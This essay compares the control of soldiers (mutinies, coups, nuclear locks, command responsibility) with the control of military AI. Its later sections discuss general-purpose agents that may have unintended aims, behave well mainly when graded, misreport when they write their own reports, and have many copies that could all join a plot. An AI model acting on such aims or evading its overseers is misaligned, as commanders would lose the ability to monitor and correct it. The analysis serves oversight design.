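Mutinies are easier to count than secret killings because mutineers have to make themselves known. *Military mutinies and defections* (2024) quotes the scholar Jaclyn Johnson, who defines a mutiny as collective insubordination by troops who revolt against lawful authority but do not seek executive power. Mutineers may want better pay, new commanders or fewer orders to repress civilians. Johnson's database contains 474 mutinies up to 2018, and a widely used list of coup attempts contains the same number for that period, so mutinies and coup attempts seem to be about equally common.

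Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2022) catalogued mutinies in Africa between 1950 and 2018. Most African countries had experienced at least one, and mutinies became more frequent after the Cold War. They rarely turned into coups, but a country that had a mutiny was more likely to have a coup later. The mutiny may not cause the coup, since bad pay or a losing war could lead to both.

Niger's army seized power in 2023 and promised to defeat the country's jihadist insurgents, but the fighting got worse. In 2025, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over their living conditions and lack of supplies. When senior officers flew in to negotiate, the soldiers detained them, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). In the article, Salah Ben Hammou argues that junior officers and frontline troops suffer the consequences of a failing war but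 have little say in how their superiors fight it.

On 29 August 2026 some of these frontline troops attacked in the capital, taking fellow soldiers hostage at an air base and exchanging fire with loyal troops near the presidential palace. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that they outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them and held out until Russian troops joined the fight against them on the ground and from the air. Russia has only 200 to 300 personnel in the country. State television later showed dozens of soldiers whom the authorities had captured or killed. ABC News calls the revolt a mutiny and Ben Hammou calls it a failed coup. They may both be right, because troops who revolt over a grievance can decide during the revolt to overthrow the president.

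### Wagner's mutiny

The most dangerous recent mutiny against a nuclear power came from the Wagner Group, a force the Russian government had created to do what its regular army could not. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer with ties to Vladimir Putin, founded Wagner in 2014, and Russia used it in Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic and later Ukraine. *Russia after the Wagner Mutiny* (Lassila and Zavadskaya, 2023) argues that the usual label of private army is misleading, because Wagner had contracts with the defence ministry and was in practice an army unit with more freedom than the others. Prigozhin said he recruited 50,000 convicts by promising them an amnesty, and that 10,000 of them died in the battle for Bakhmut (ABC News, *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin*).

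Prigozhin spent months accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from his men. The ministry then ordered Wagner to sign contracts with the regular military, which would have ended his independence. On 23 and 24 June 2023 his fighters seized the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow. He claimed to have 25,000 men. David Sharp, a military analyst who spoke to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023), doubted that figure, and estimates go as low as about 8,000.

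The column shot down several military aircraft and killed more than a dozen airmen. Sharp knew of video evidence of only one loss, a Ka-52 attack helicopter, but he also cited reports that five other helicopters and an Il-22 command plane were lost. Jennings, in *Russian Air Force suffers significant losses in Wagner mutiny*, likewise relied on footage that nobody could verify. Sharp thought bombers could have destroyed most of the column if the government had sent them. Instead, the president of Belarus brokered an amnesty, and Prigozhin turned back within a day.

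This was a mutiny by Johnson's definition if Prigozhin really wanted to remove the two military leaders and not Putin. It also depended on shirking by others, since many Russian security officers did not want to fight Wagner.

Putin's mistake is clear in hindsight, but Prigozhin's position was also risky. Biberman notes in *The Putin-Prigozhin Game of Proxies* that scholars usually study such relationships from the principal's side, although the principal can also be the threat. A subordinate who has become powerful may rebel because he fears his master will destroy him. On 23 August Prigozhin's plane crashed, killing all ten people on board. American intelligence officials concluded in a preliminary assessment that someone had deliberately caused an explosion. The Kremlin denies involvement.

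### Soldiers who seize power

Feaver calls a coup "the ultimate in shirking", because the old agent becomes the new principal. Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts, mentioned above, includes any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the head of government. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They have provisionally added the August revolt in Niger.

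The largest count comes from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois. It covers the years from 1945 to early 2026 and contains 1,161 events:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Coups that succeeded | 472 |
| Attempts that failed | 408 |
| Conspiracies that never became attempts | 281 |

Excluding conspiracies, plotters made 880 attempts, about 11 a year worldwide, and succeeded in 54% of them. That rate overstates a typical plotter's chances, because people who expect to fail tend to give up early and some conspiracies never come to light. Still, it helps explain why the threat of punishment deters coups so poorly. Plotters who succeed take control of the courts that could punish them, so they don't have to keep hiding as deserters do.

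Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, found that civilians led a small number of the coups between 1950 and 2020. Senior officers were the largest group among the military leaders, but lower ranks led a substantial share, so governments cannot protect themselves just by watching their generals. Coups still happen. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) counted two successful coups and one foiled attempt in Africa within eight weeks.

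### The tools of control

Armies and governments have developed many ways to reduce these risks, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Tool | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Superiors promote people they trust | Candidates hide their faults, and loyal people may be incompetent |
| Drill | Repetition makes obedience a habit under fire | Soldiers may obey bad orders from habit too |
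| Monitoring | Inspectors, journalists and rival services look for misconduct | Soldiers can hide it or falsify reports |
| Punishment | Offenders lose rank, pay or liberty | Somebody must be strong enough to impose it |
| Divided authority | No one person or force can act alone | Action is slower, and the parts may not cooperate |
| Physical locks | The weapon does not work without a code | The code may not arrive when it is needed |

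Selecting commanders is hard because the personality that makes a good battlefield commander may also make a troublesome subordinate. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that officers who lose independence because of better monitoring will bargain more with the president over the resources for an operation. A general who can no longer ignore an order without being noticed may instead demand more troops before carrying it out.

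Feaver doubts that his theory works where an army does not accept the government's right to punish it. *Agency Theory* is more optimistic, because foreign governments can punish plotters when their own government can't. In 1998, for example, southern African states sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. But the African Union's action against Mauritania did not reverse the 2005 coup there, so outside punishment is an uncertain deterrent.

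Russia's divided security agencies protected Putin from a coup but left him exposed to a mutiny. Boris Yeltsin split the Soviet security service, the KGB, into separate agencies. Putin kept them separate and in 2016 added a National Guard under a close ally, so no single agency could easily overthrow him. But Lassila and Zavadskaya argue that officials who had learned to prize loyalty and avoid risk did not act on their own initiative or work together when Wagner marched. Putin's government responded to the mutiny by letting regional governors form armed units and by giving the National Guard tanks, which spreads weapons even more widely.

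### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of the problem, because a single act of disobedience could kill millions. The forces that hold them must always fire when they receive a valid order and must never fire without one. Measures that help meet one of these requirements often make the other harder to meet. Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma" in an earlier book.

Around 1960, American nuclear bombs hung under the wings of allied aircraft that stood ready for take-off in Europe. Visiting members of Congress found that little more than an American sentry with a rifle prevented an allied pilot from leaving with one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in NATO's European forces. These locks block the arming mechanism until somebody enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after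 too many wrong guesses. The locks guard against thieves and terrorists, but also against allies and American soldiers whom Washington could not fully trust.

Many officers disliked the locks because an enemy could kill the people who held the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until the 1970s so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

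Launching a missile also takes at least two people. Suppose that one officer in 10,000 would launch without an order, and that 99% would launch when ordered to. If officers behave independently, then

| | Launch without an order | Launch when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Two officers, both needed | 1 in 100 million | about 98% |

Requiring a second officer makes a rogue launch far less likely but a valid launch slightly less reliable. The Air Force makes up for the lost reliability with spare crews in separate bunkers, who can launch the same missiles. The figure of 1 in 100 million is too optimistic, however, because two people on the same shift may believe the same false message, or one may persuade or threaten the other.

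Britain relies more on selecting reliable people than on locking its nuclear weapons. The Royal Navy resisted locks in the 1960s, partly because it thought they would insult its senior officers. Its submarine crews can fire without a code from London, and they need this ability to retaliate after an attack that has destroyed the city.

Locks make disloyalty less dangerous without making anybody more loyal. They suit weapons that are few and that nobody expects to use. They are impractical for rifles, because an infantryman under fire can't wait for headquarters to unlock his weapon.

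### Command responsibility

When control fails and soldiers commit war crimes, courts can punish their commander as well as the culprits. To convict the commander under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors have to prove three things.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for soldiers' crimes only if the commander had effective control over the soldiers, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes. Rank alone is not enough, since a general whose troops have mutinied may have lost this control. The commander must also have known about the crimes, or should have known, and must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them or punish those responsible.

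Miller (2021) stresses in *Command Responsibility* that commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information. Without this duty, the law would reward officers for not asking questions. The doctrine of command responsibility covers every level of command, including civilian leaders.

Distance makes these cases hard to prove. In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, sent troops to the Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and looted. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country. The Australian inquiry found no evidence that officers at troop commander level or above knew about the killings in Afghanistan.

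### Who answers for a machine?

Taken literally, the doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit machines. It makes a commander answer for a subordinate's crime, and a drone cannot commit a crime because it has no criminal intent. Nor can the threat of prison deter it. But if an officer launches a drone knowing that it misidentifies tractors as tanks, a court can hold the officer liable for that decision without treating the drone as a subordinate.

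Miller, a US Army lawyer, wants to apply commanders' existing duties to autonomous weapons. In his view, people have meaningful control of such a weapon if its design lets commanders meet those duties. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, explain this to their troops, limit at least when and where it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected. Like Wood, Miller does not require control over every shot, and he notes that commanders don't directly control each use of force by their soldiers either.

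In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue for a stricter condition, that commanders cannot be responsible for an errant system unless they can control it or at least turn it off. This seems fair to an officer who received a faulty weapon, but without exceptions it would let commanders escape blame by choosing weapons that nobody can stop. It makes more sense to hold them responsible for the decision to launch, as Wood does.

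Other people can also answer for a machine's mistake. Technicians may have missed a fault, testers may have passed a weapon that was not ready, officials may have bought it without checking that it met the requirements, and the manufacturer may have concealed a defect. Miller would hold a senior commander to account for passing on false figures about the weapon's reliability, along with any junior commander who should have known better. Armies already do something similar, since they often discipline an officer for a private's mistake.

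But all of the many possible culprits may have acted reasonably, and the weapon may still do something that none of them could have foreseen. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor whom Miller cites, regards this as a gap in the law. Miller replies that this can happen only once, because the danger is foreseeable after the first accident. He compares this to a guided bomb that goes astray through an unexpected fault. The pilot has probably committed no crime, but a commander who keeps using such bombs without investigating may well be committing one.

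That works best when accidents happen one at a time. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing once in every 1,000 attacks. Testers who run 500 trials have a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of never seeing the mistake. If the army then uses 2,000 identical drones in a week, each for one attack, it should expect two mistakes. It could get many more if one unfamiliar type of vehicle triggers the fault, because every drone that meets one may attack before anyone investigates the first case. Miller also concedes that engineers often cannot reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did, and he thinks commanders would then have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

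Crootof has proposed making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty. This would compensate victims' families and give defence ministries a reason to test more carefully. It would not satisfy people who think somebody should go to prison, but it would be unjust to convict an officer who did nothing wrong.

Decision-support software creates the opposite risk, that an officer will take the blame for a choice that was barely theirs. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended. The commander did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it, yet remains responsible under Australian law. Australia has published principles for military AI but no standard for this situation. The article proposes that units require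 a second officer's approval for riskier strikes, flag targets when the model's training data is in doubt, and record which model made each recommendation, to help investigators establish what the commander could reasonably have known.

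## Whether AI systems are harder to control than soldiers

An officer with 90 seconds to judge an AI model's advice has little control over the model, but officers have often had little control over their soldiers either. An army deciding whether to give a job to a machine has to compare the machine with the people who do the job now, not just check whether the machine sometimes fails.

Two writers think machines do well in that comparison. Kyle Bogosian, who once served in a field artillery unit, argued in a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that campaigning against autonomous weapons was a mistake. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, makes a fuller case. He is a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen. Their points add up to an argument with four premises:

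1. Armies already delegate killing to people they control imperfectly.
2. Many human failures come from fear, anger, fatigue and ambition, which machines lack.
3. Engineers can specify, test, log and update machines centrally.
4. Armies will not field weapons they cannot trust.

If all of this is true, an army that replaces soldiers with machines should not lose control and may even gain some. Bogosian focuses on delegation and the strict standards armies set for equipment, while Heller focuses on human weakness and how much more thoroughly people can train machines than soldiers. Both mainly ask whether machines would do less harm and break the law of war less often. Control is a slightly different question, because a drone might kill fewer civilians than an infantry platoon and still be harder to call back.

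### Armies already kill by procedure

Bogosian describes how an artillery bombardment works. An officer in the field requests fire on an enemy position, perhaps relying on others' earlier analysis. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates for the risk to civilians and friendly troops, then passes the firing angle to the gun crews. Everyone does one job under procedures set beforehand, and nobody deliberates about the killing as a whole. Bogosian calls the rules of engagement an algorithm that soldiers memorise.

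In *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor who also works on self-driving cars, similarly sees armies as "complex systems of autonomous agents" whose interactions are more complicated than any chain of command. He assumes that people and machines are both flawed. He thinks it is more important whether the whole force stays robust when any part of it fails than whether that part is a person or a machine.

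Smith also asks how machines might control people. A launch code stops most people from firing a missile, and a geofence (a boundary programmed into a weapon) could stop a gunner from shelling a hospital. He worries that a general demand for human control could obstruct such devices, because they take choices away from the soldier. Similarly, most cars don't have locks that stop drunk people from driving, though manufacturers could fit them and they would save many lives. Smith accepts that the comparison has limits, because a lock that wrongly stops a soldier from firing may get that soldier killed. Soldiers may also shoot more readily if they expect the weapon to avoid hitting the wrong people.

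It can even be unclear whether a machine is restraining an attack or making one. Smith's example is an advanced cluster munition, which scatters smaller munitions that each look for a single target and disable themselves if they don't find one. One could say that the pilot attacked an area and the machine spared most of it, or that the machine chose what to attack, but the pilot has the same amount of control either way.

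All this shows that control was imperfect before AI, but machines could still make it worse. In Bogosian's example, several people see the request for fire, and any of them might notice that the coordinates are in the middle of a village. A program that did all their jobs would be faster, but it would remove those separate chances to catch the mistake. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, add that even soldiers who cannot see their targets understand what it means to kill someone. This is mostly a moral point, but it also matters in practice, because people who know what an order is for can sometimes tell when it no longer makes sense.

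### Fear, anger and fatigue

Heller's main complaint is that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps his emotions in check. Human Rights Watch, for instance, imagined a soldier who meets a frightened mother and her children playing with toy guns. It argued that a person, unlike a machine, could recognise that the mother was afraid and the children were playing.

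Heller agrees that a person might recognise them in perfect conditions. He then imagines the soldier as a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified and recently watched a close friend die. The boys are now fifteen and the toy guns look real. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or pull the trigger before thinking.

Heller cites a large body of research to show that the second soldier is more realistic. In a US Army study of 2,000 soldiers, a quarter could not hit six out of ten targets in simulated combat. In another study, anxiety reduced the accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Researchers found that simulated combat impaired the thinking of Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk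 would have. In a test with police officers, anxiety nearly doubled the rate of wrong decisions, and the officers shot about one in five suspects who were surrendering.

Better training does not seem to solve this. Heller cites a study in which naval officers had to judge how dangerous approaching aircraft were, and the experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees. The US Army has looked at ways to make soldiers question their first impressions, but most of these take time, and soldiers under fire have very little of it.

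People also make biased decisions when they are not in immediate danger. Before American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, they took an arch on the building as a sign that they had found a nearby Taliban base. Arches are common in the region, so the arch was not evidence that the building was the base.

The evidence about soldiers is strong, but Heller's evidence about machines is much weaker. Schwarz and Renic accuse him of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine, while he accuses his opponents of the reverse. He cited a company's figure of 94.78% accuracy to support the claim that machines can recognise objects as well as people do. His figure of nearly 95% for a weapon detector came from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. The 94.78% figure is unlikely to hold in a war, among smoke, camouflage and wrecked vehicles,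 and even if it did, a system that looked at 1,000 objects would get about 52 of them wrong.

Machines also fail in ways that people usually don't. A target recogniser might mistake a tractor for a tank because the soil is an unfamiliar colour, an error that even a tired soldier is unlikely to make. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore removes errors caused by fear and fatigue but introduces others, and only measurement can show which set is larger for a particular task.

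Emotion does not explain all of the worst human conduct. Renic and Schwarz (2023) point out in *Crimes of Dispassion* that people have carried out colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide systematically. A machine without emotions would not have made those killings less likely. This is a reason to worry about who gives the orders, but it does not make machines harder for a commander to control.

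Ambition drives many coups, but ships' guns and programs that recognise tanks have none. It is less certain that general-purpose agents lack it, because training sometimes gives models aims that their developers did not choose.

Heller later replied to his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), saying that his argument does not depend on machines already being good. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon would obey the law of war at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state seeking to use it must show this. He thinks machines may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities they may need decades or never meet it.

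This test is sensible, but an army would find it hard to apply. Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that there are no good statistics on how often people choose the wrong target, and that states have not agreed what error rate would be too high. She also doubts that human error can be separated from machine error. If people mislabel the training photographs, software then flags the wrong house, and an officer approves the target after 20 seconds, all three have contributed to the mistake.

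Heller answers that psychologists have measured human decisions in realistic conditions and that armies know how accurately their soldiers shoot. Those figures help, but we can infer little from an infantryman's hit rate about how often he mistakes a farmer for a fighter and fires at him, which is the rate to compare with the drone's.

### Tests, logs and updates

Machines have an advantage over soldiers in training. Heller argues that the number and realism of training situations limit how well an army can prepare anyone for battle. Machines can go through many more situations because they don't need to eat, sleep or visit their families. Exercises for machines can also be more realistic because they don't need to recreate the fear of death, which no exercise can do for soldiers.

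Heller also proposes "meaningful human certification", in which people would choose lawful targets beforehand and certify that the weapon could attack them at least as well as soldiers could.

AI systems are also easier to investigate and correct than soldiers. After a mistaken attack, investigators can feed the recorded camera images into a copy of the software to see whether it makes the same mistake, then change one detail, such as the shadow on a vehicle, and try again. They can't do this with a soldier, who may have forgotten what he saw or may lie about it. Once engineers find the fault, they can correct it in every drone overnight, whereas an army has to retrain 1,000 soldiers to change a habit, and some will slip back into it.

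Tests cover only the situations that testers thought of. Bo warns that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, which wars produce constantly. Heller replies that this is equally true of soldiers, since no training can prepare them for everything. He is right, but when their training doesn't cover a situation, soldiers can still draw on the great deal they have learned from living among people for at least eighteen years.

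In 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly believed the alarm was false and did not alert his superiors to an attack. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The warning system could not have made that inference because it contained no knowledge of war. A modern language model could make it because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, though it might not do so every time. The lack of common sense is therefore a stronger objection to warning systems and target recognisers than to general-purpose agents.

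War also provides poor training data. Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI succeeds because companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise and stable rules. A delivery company can learn from thousands of journeys a day, but an army may fight a particular enemy once in a generation, and that enemy will try to deceive it. Simulations can supply more practice, but people have to decide what goes into them, so the training leaves out whatever those people fail to imagine.

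Lindsay also questions whether machines can simply replace soldiers. An army full of AI systems will need people to prepare data, maintain models and coordinate the results, just as cars needed roads, repair shops and petrol stations when they replaced horses. Lindsay thinks this work could become too complicated to manage. An army could therefore lose control of the organisation that runs its drones even if it controls each drone well.

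Software also can't be punished. This hardly matters for a target recogniser, but it matters more for an agent that might pursue aims of its own. Training such an agent not to misbehave is a little like punishing it, but developers can only correct the misbehaviour they detect. The research on reward-seeking suggests that a model can learn to behave well mainly when it expects to be graded. Soldiers also behave better when they expect an inspection, which is why officers make some inspections without warning.

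Central updating also has a drawback, since a bad update spreads as quickly as a good one. Soldiers don't carry this risk to the same degree, because 1,000 of them can't be taught the same bad habit overnight. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An enemy who got into an army's update system could deliberately cause a similar failure.

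### Do armies field only what they trust?

Bogosian argues that if armed forces decide that machines are good enough to replace soldiers in battlefield decisions, the machines will probably be at least as good as soldiers at avoiding errors. He adds that armies make their equipment hard to break into, and that people will demand more safety from machines that kill than from any others. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula thinks that autonomous weapons could comply with the law and improve on current practice, given responsible design and suitable controls.

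The Pentagon's caution over its wide-area submunition is some evidence for this. An army also has an obvious reason to reject a drone that shoots its own troops.

An army has less reason to reject a weapon that shoots civilians than one that shoots its own soldiers. Friendly soldiers and vehicles can carry transponders that signal a drone not to fire, but farmers and refugees don't have them. A drone could therefore be very safe for the army that owns it and still be unable to tell a civilian from an enemy. Armies can also trust a weapon too much, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft.

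Rivalry makes matters worse, because an army may field a weapon that it knows is not ready. Suppose another year of testing would prevent failures that the army counts as a loss of 5. Going without the weapon for that year would bring a 10% risk of losing a war, which it counts as a loss of 100. The expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × 100 = 10

This is more than 5, so the army fields the weapon now. Its rival makes the same calculation, and both end up with unreliable weapons, though both might have preferred to wait.

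The Pentagon shows signs of such haste. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI. Some of those barriers may be pointless paperwork that can be removed without weakening any test, but the budget request to cut the Pentagon's testing office by two thirds makes it harder to believe that testing will be unaffected.

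Supporters of the argument can fairly answer that armies don't trust all their soldiers either. Russia sent tens of thousands of convicts to fight in Ukraine through the Wagner Group. Desperate governments use whatever they have, human or not, so the premise that armies field only what they trust seems false for both soldiers and AI systems.

### A thousand small failures or one large one

The comparison so far has been between one soldier and one machine. An army has thousands of each, so it matters a great deal whether they fail separately or together.

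Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 0.1% chance of failing badly during an operation, for example by shooting at the wrong people. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Now suppose that 1,000 drones run the same software, and that the operation has a 0.1% chance of triggering a hidden fault that makes all of them fail. The expected number of failures is again 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, but either every drone fails or none does.

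| | 1,000 soldiers who fail independently | 1,000 drones with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

Drones that share a fault can all fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An army can cope with one soldier who fails, because the others can stop him, take over his post and report what happened, but if 1,000 drones fail in the same minute, it may have nothing left to stop them with.

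The drones will also look safer than the soldiers nearly all the time. On average, they have no failures in 999 out of 1,000 operations, while the soldiers have at least one in most operations. A commander who judged by experience would probably trust the drones more each year until the fault appeared.

A similar calculation applies to plots. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each is willing to join with a probability of one half, which is very high. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 are willing is

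(1/2)²⁰ = 1 in 1,048,576

or about one in a million. Any officer who is unwilling can also warn the government. If 20 copies of one AI model held the same posts, and the model had a one-half chance of being disposed to join, all 20 might decide alike. The chance of a full set of plotters would then be one half, and no copy would be there to give the warning.

These numbers exaggerate the difference, because soldiers share orders, training, rumours and enemies, so their failures are not independent. Heller describes research on groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to agree with each other even when they privately have doubts. It is strongest in close-knit groups with firm leaders, under threat and short of time, conditions that are common in infantry platoons. Suppose that 5% of each soldier's 0.1% risk comes from something the whole force shares, such as a badly written order. The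 chance that all 1,000 fail together is then at least 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. This is much more realistic than 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰, though still only a twentieth of the drones' risk.

Plotters also approach officers who are likely to join, such as old friends, men from the same regiment and people with the same grievance. If each of 20 such officers is 95% likely to join, the chance that all of them will is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This is one reason coups happen much more often than the first calculation suggests.

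Copies of a model do not always behave alike. The models asked about nuclear crises often gave different answers when researchers repeated a question. If whether a copy joined a plot depended on that kind of random variation, recruiting 20 copies would be about as hard as recruiting 20 officers. But if it depended on something that training had built into the model, every copy would share it. An army cannot easily find out beforehand which is the case.

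Armies can also vary their software. If the 1,000 drones ran ten different programs with unrelated faults, 100 drones to each, the expected number of failures would still be one. There would be about a 1% chance that some program failed, but that would normally disable only 100 drones. It is difficult to make the faults unrelated. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Ten target-recognition programs trained on the same photographs would presumably share even more mistakes.

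When one AI system supervises another, a second copy of the same model is a poor check because it may have the same blind spots and aims. A person, a simple rule, or a model trained by a different company on different data would be a better check.

### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Both sides of the argument can learn from an incident in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers up a mountain ridge in the Khowst region of Afghanistan. They had been fighting for twenty hours, taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. Ramos's snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded,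 and one of them nearly lost his sight.

Much of this fits Heller's account of human weakness. The men were exhausted and in danger, and they expected to see the enemy. Ramos thinks that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. If it had also tracked every Ranger's position, it might have warned him that some were close to the place his snipers were describing.

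The incident also shows how human errors can go together. Suppose each of the three sources was wrong in one such report out of ten. If they were independent, all three would be wrong together only once in 1,000 times. But the snipers and gunners may have known about the intercepts. If a misleading intercept made each of them wrong half the time, the chance that all three were wrong would be

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%

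which is 25 times as high. Ramos seemed to have three pieces of evidence, but he may have had little more than one.

Ramos nevertheless concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. He argues that soldiers in close ground combat have to judge what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and software only compares the image with patterns it has learned. His own story fits this argument poorly, because in it human judgment failed despite having every advantage, so the story alone cannot show that humans should make the final decision.

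The case does show that replacing Ramos with a machine might not have helped. A machine given the same intercepts and reports could have reached the same conclusion, and would have fired sooner. Ramos lacked a source of information that did not share the others' mistake, and such a source would have helped either a person or a machine. The error was also limited to one platoon on one ridge. Ramos learned from a radio call that something had gone wrong, and he immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. If software had made the decision, and every platoon in the country had been using the same version, a similar error might have happened in several places before anyone understood it.

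Ramos and Heller disagree less than one would expect. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in well-ordered airspace. Heller expects machines to overtake soldiers first in these settings, and thinks they may never do so in close fighting in cities. They mainly disagree about whether the remaining gap between machines and soldiers is permanent. Ramos thinks more data and computing power cannot close it, while Heller wants to wait and measure.

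### The answer depends on the machine

AI systems range from a ship's gun to an agent that drafts war plans, and they differ from each other at least as much as they differ from soldiers. The table compares soldiers with three classes of system. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| | Soldiers | Fixed-function weapons | Learned target recognition | General-purpose agents |
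|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Fair, but worse under stress | High where the rules fit the situation | Good in familiar surroundings, poor in new ones | Low, since small changes in wording can matter |
| Speed | Often slow enough for others to step in | Faster than a person can check | Faster than a person can check | Fast, with many copies working at once |
| Correlation of failures | Moderate, through shared orders and culture | High among identical weapons | High among copies | High among copies, with some random variation |
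| Detectability | Soldiers can hide misconduct | Engineers can usually trace the fault | Errors show after an attack, but are hard to explain | Poor if the agent writes the reports |
| Deterrence | Works partly | None, and none needed | None, and none needed | Doubtful |
| Ability to plan against command | Yes | None | None | Possible, within the permissions it has |

The argument that AI systems are easier to control than soldiers largely holds for fixed-function weapons. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear and repeatable rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which have to choose under uncertainty. A ship's gun that fires at anything small, fast and heading for the ship is close to automated. It will not desert, take revenge or lie about what it did. Its speed is the main thing that makes it harder to control than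 a soldier, and its owners can limit that risk by choosing when to switch it on.

Speed is a problem for targeting software too, even when people make the final decision, as the critics in Oliverio's report warned. A platoon takes minutes or hours to attack the wrong village, and somebody may reach it by radio in that time, but targeting software can list hundreds of wrong targets before anyone has checked the first.

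The comparison with soldiers is closer for weapons that have learned to recognise targets. They cannot plot a mutiny, but their mistakes are harder to foresee than a simple gun's, and every copy makes the same ones. An army could reasonably find these weapons easier to control than pilots when used over an empty sea, but harder to control than infantry when used in a town. It would have to test them separately for each setting, as Heller proposes, and be ready to ground the whole fleet after one unexpected error.

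The argument is weakest for general-purpose agents. They may have unwanted aims, and nobody can fully specify what they will do or rely on tests to reveal it. They can also work through many steps towards a goal, which until now only human subordinates could do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent problem is now the use of modern AI in a much wider range of settings than older, narrower weapons were used in, rather than autonomy itself. The safety record of those older weapons is therefore poor evidence of how safe agents are.

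Agents are still easier to control than human staff officers in some ways. An army can test the same agent in 10,000 simulated crises before giving it real work, read every message it sends, and deny it access to weapons, money or other networks. It could not test or monitor a human officer that closely. These advantages shrink as the army gives an agent more permissions, runs more copies of it and lets it report on itself.

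Smith suggests letting people and machines supervise each other, as a partly self-driving car checks that its driver is awake while the driver watches the road. In a headquarters, a person could approve an agent's plans while a simple geofence stopped both from attacking a hospital. If the agent and the officer together let through one bad strike in 100, and the geofence failed one time in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, one bad strike on the hospital in 100,000 would get through. But if all three relied on the same outdated map, the geofence would also be in the wrong place, and the figure would be close to one in 100.

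## The danger of subordinates that never refuse

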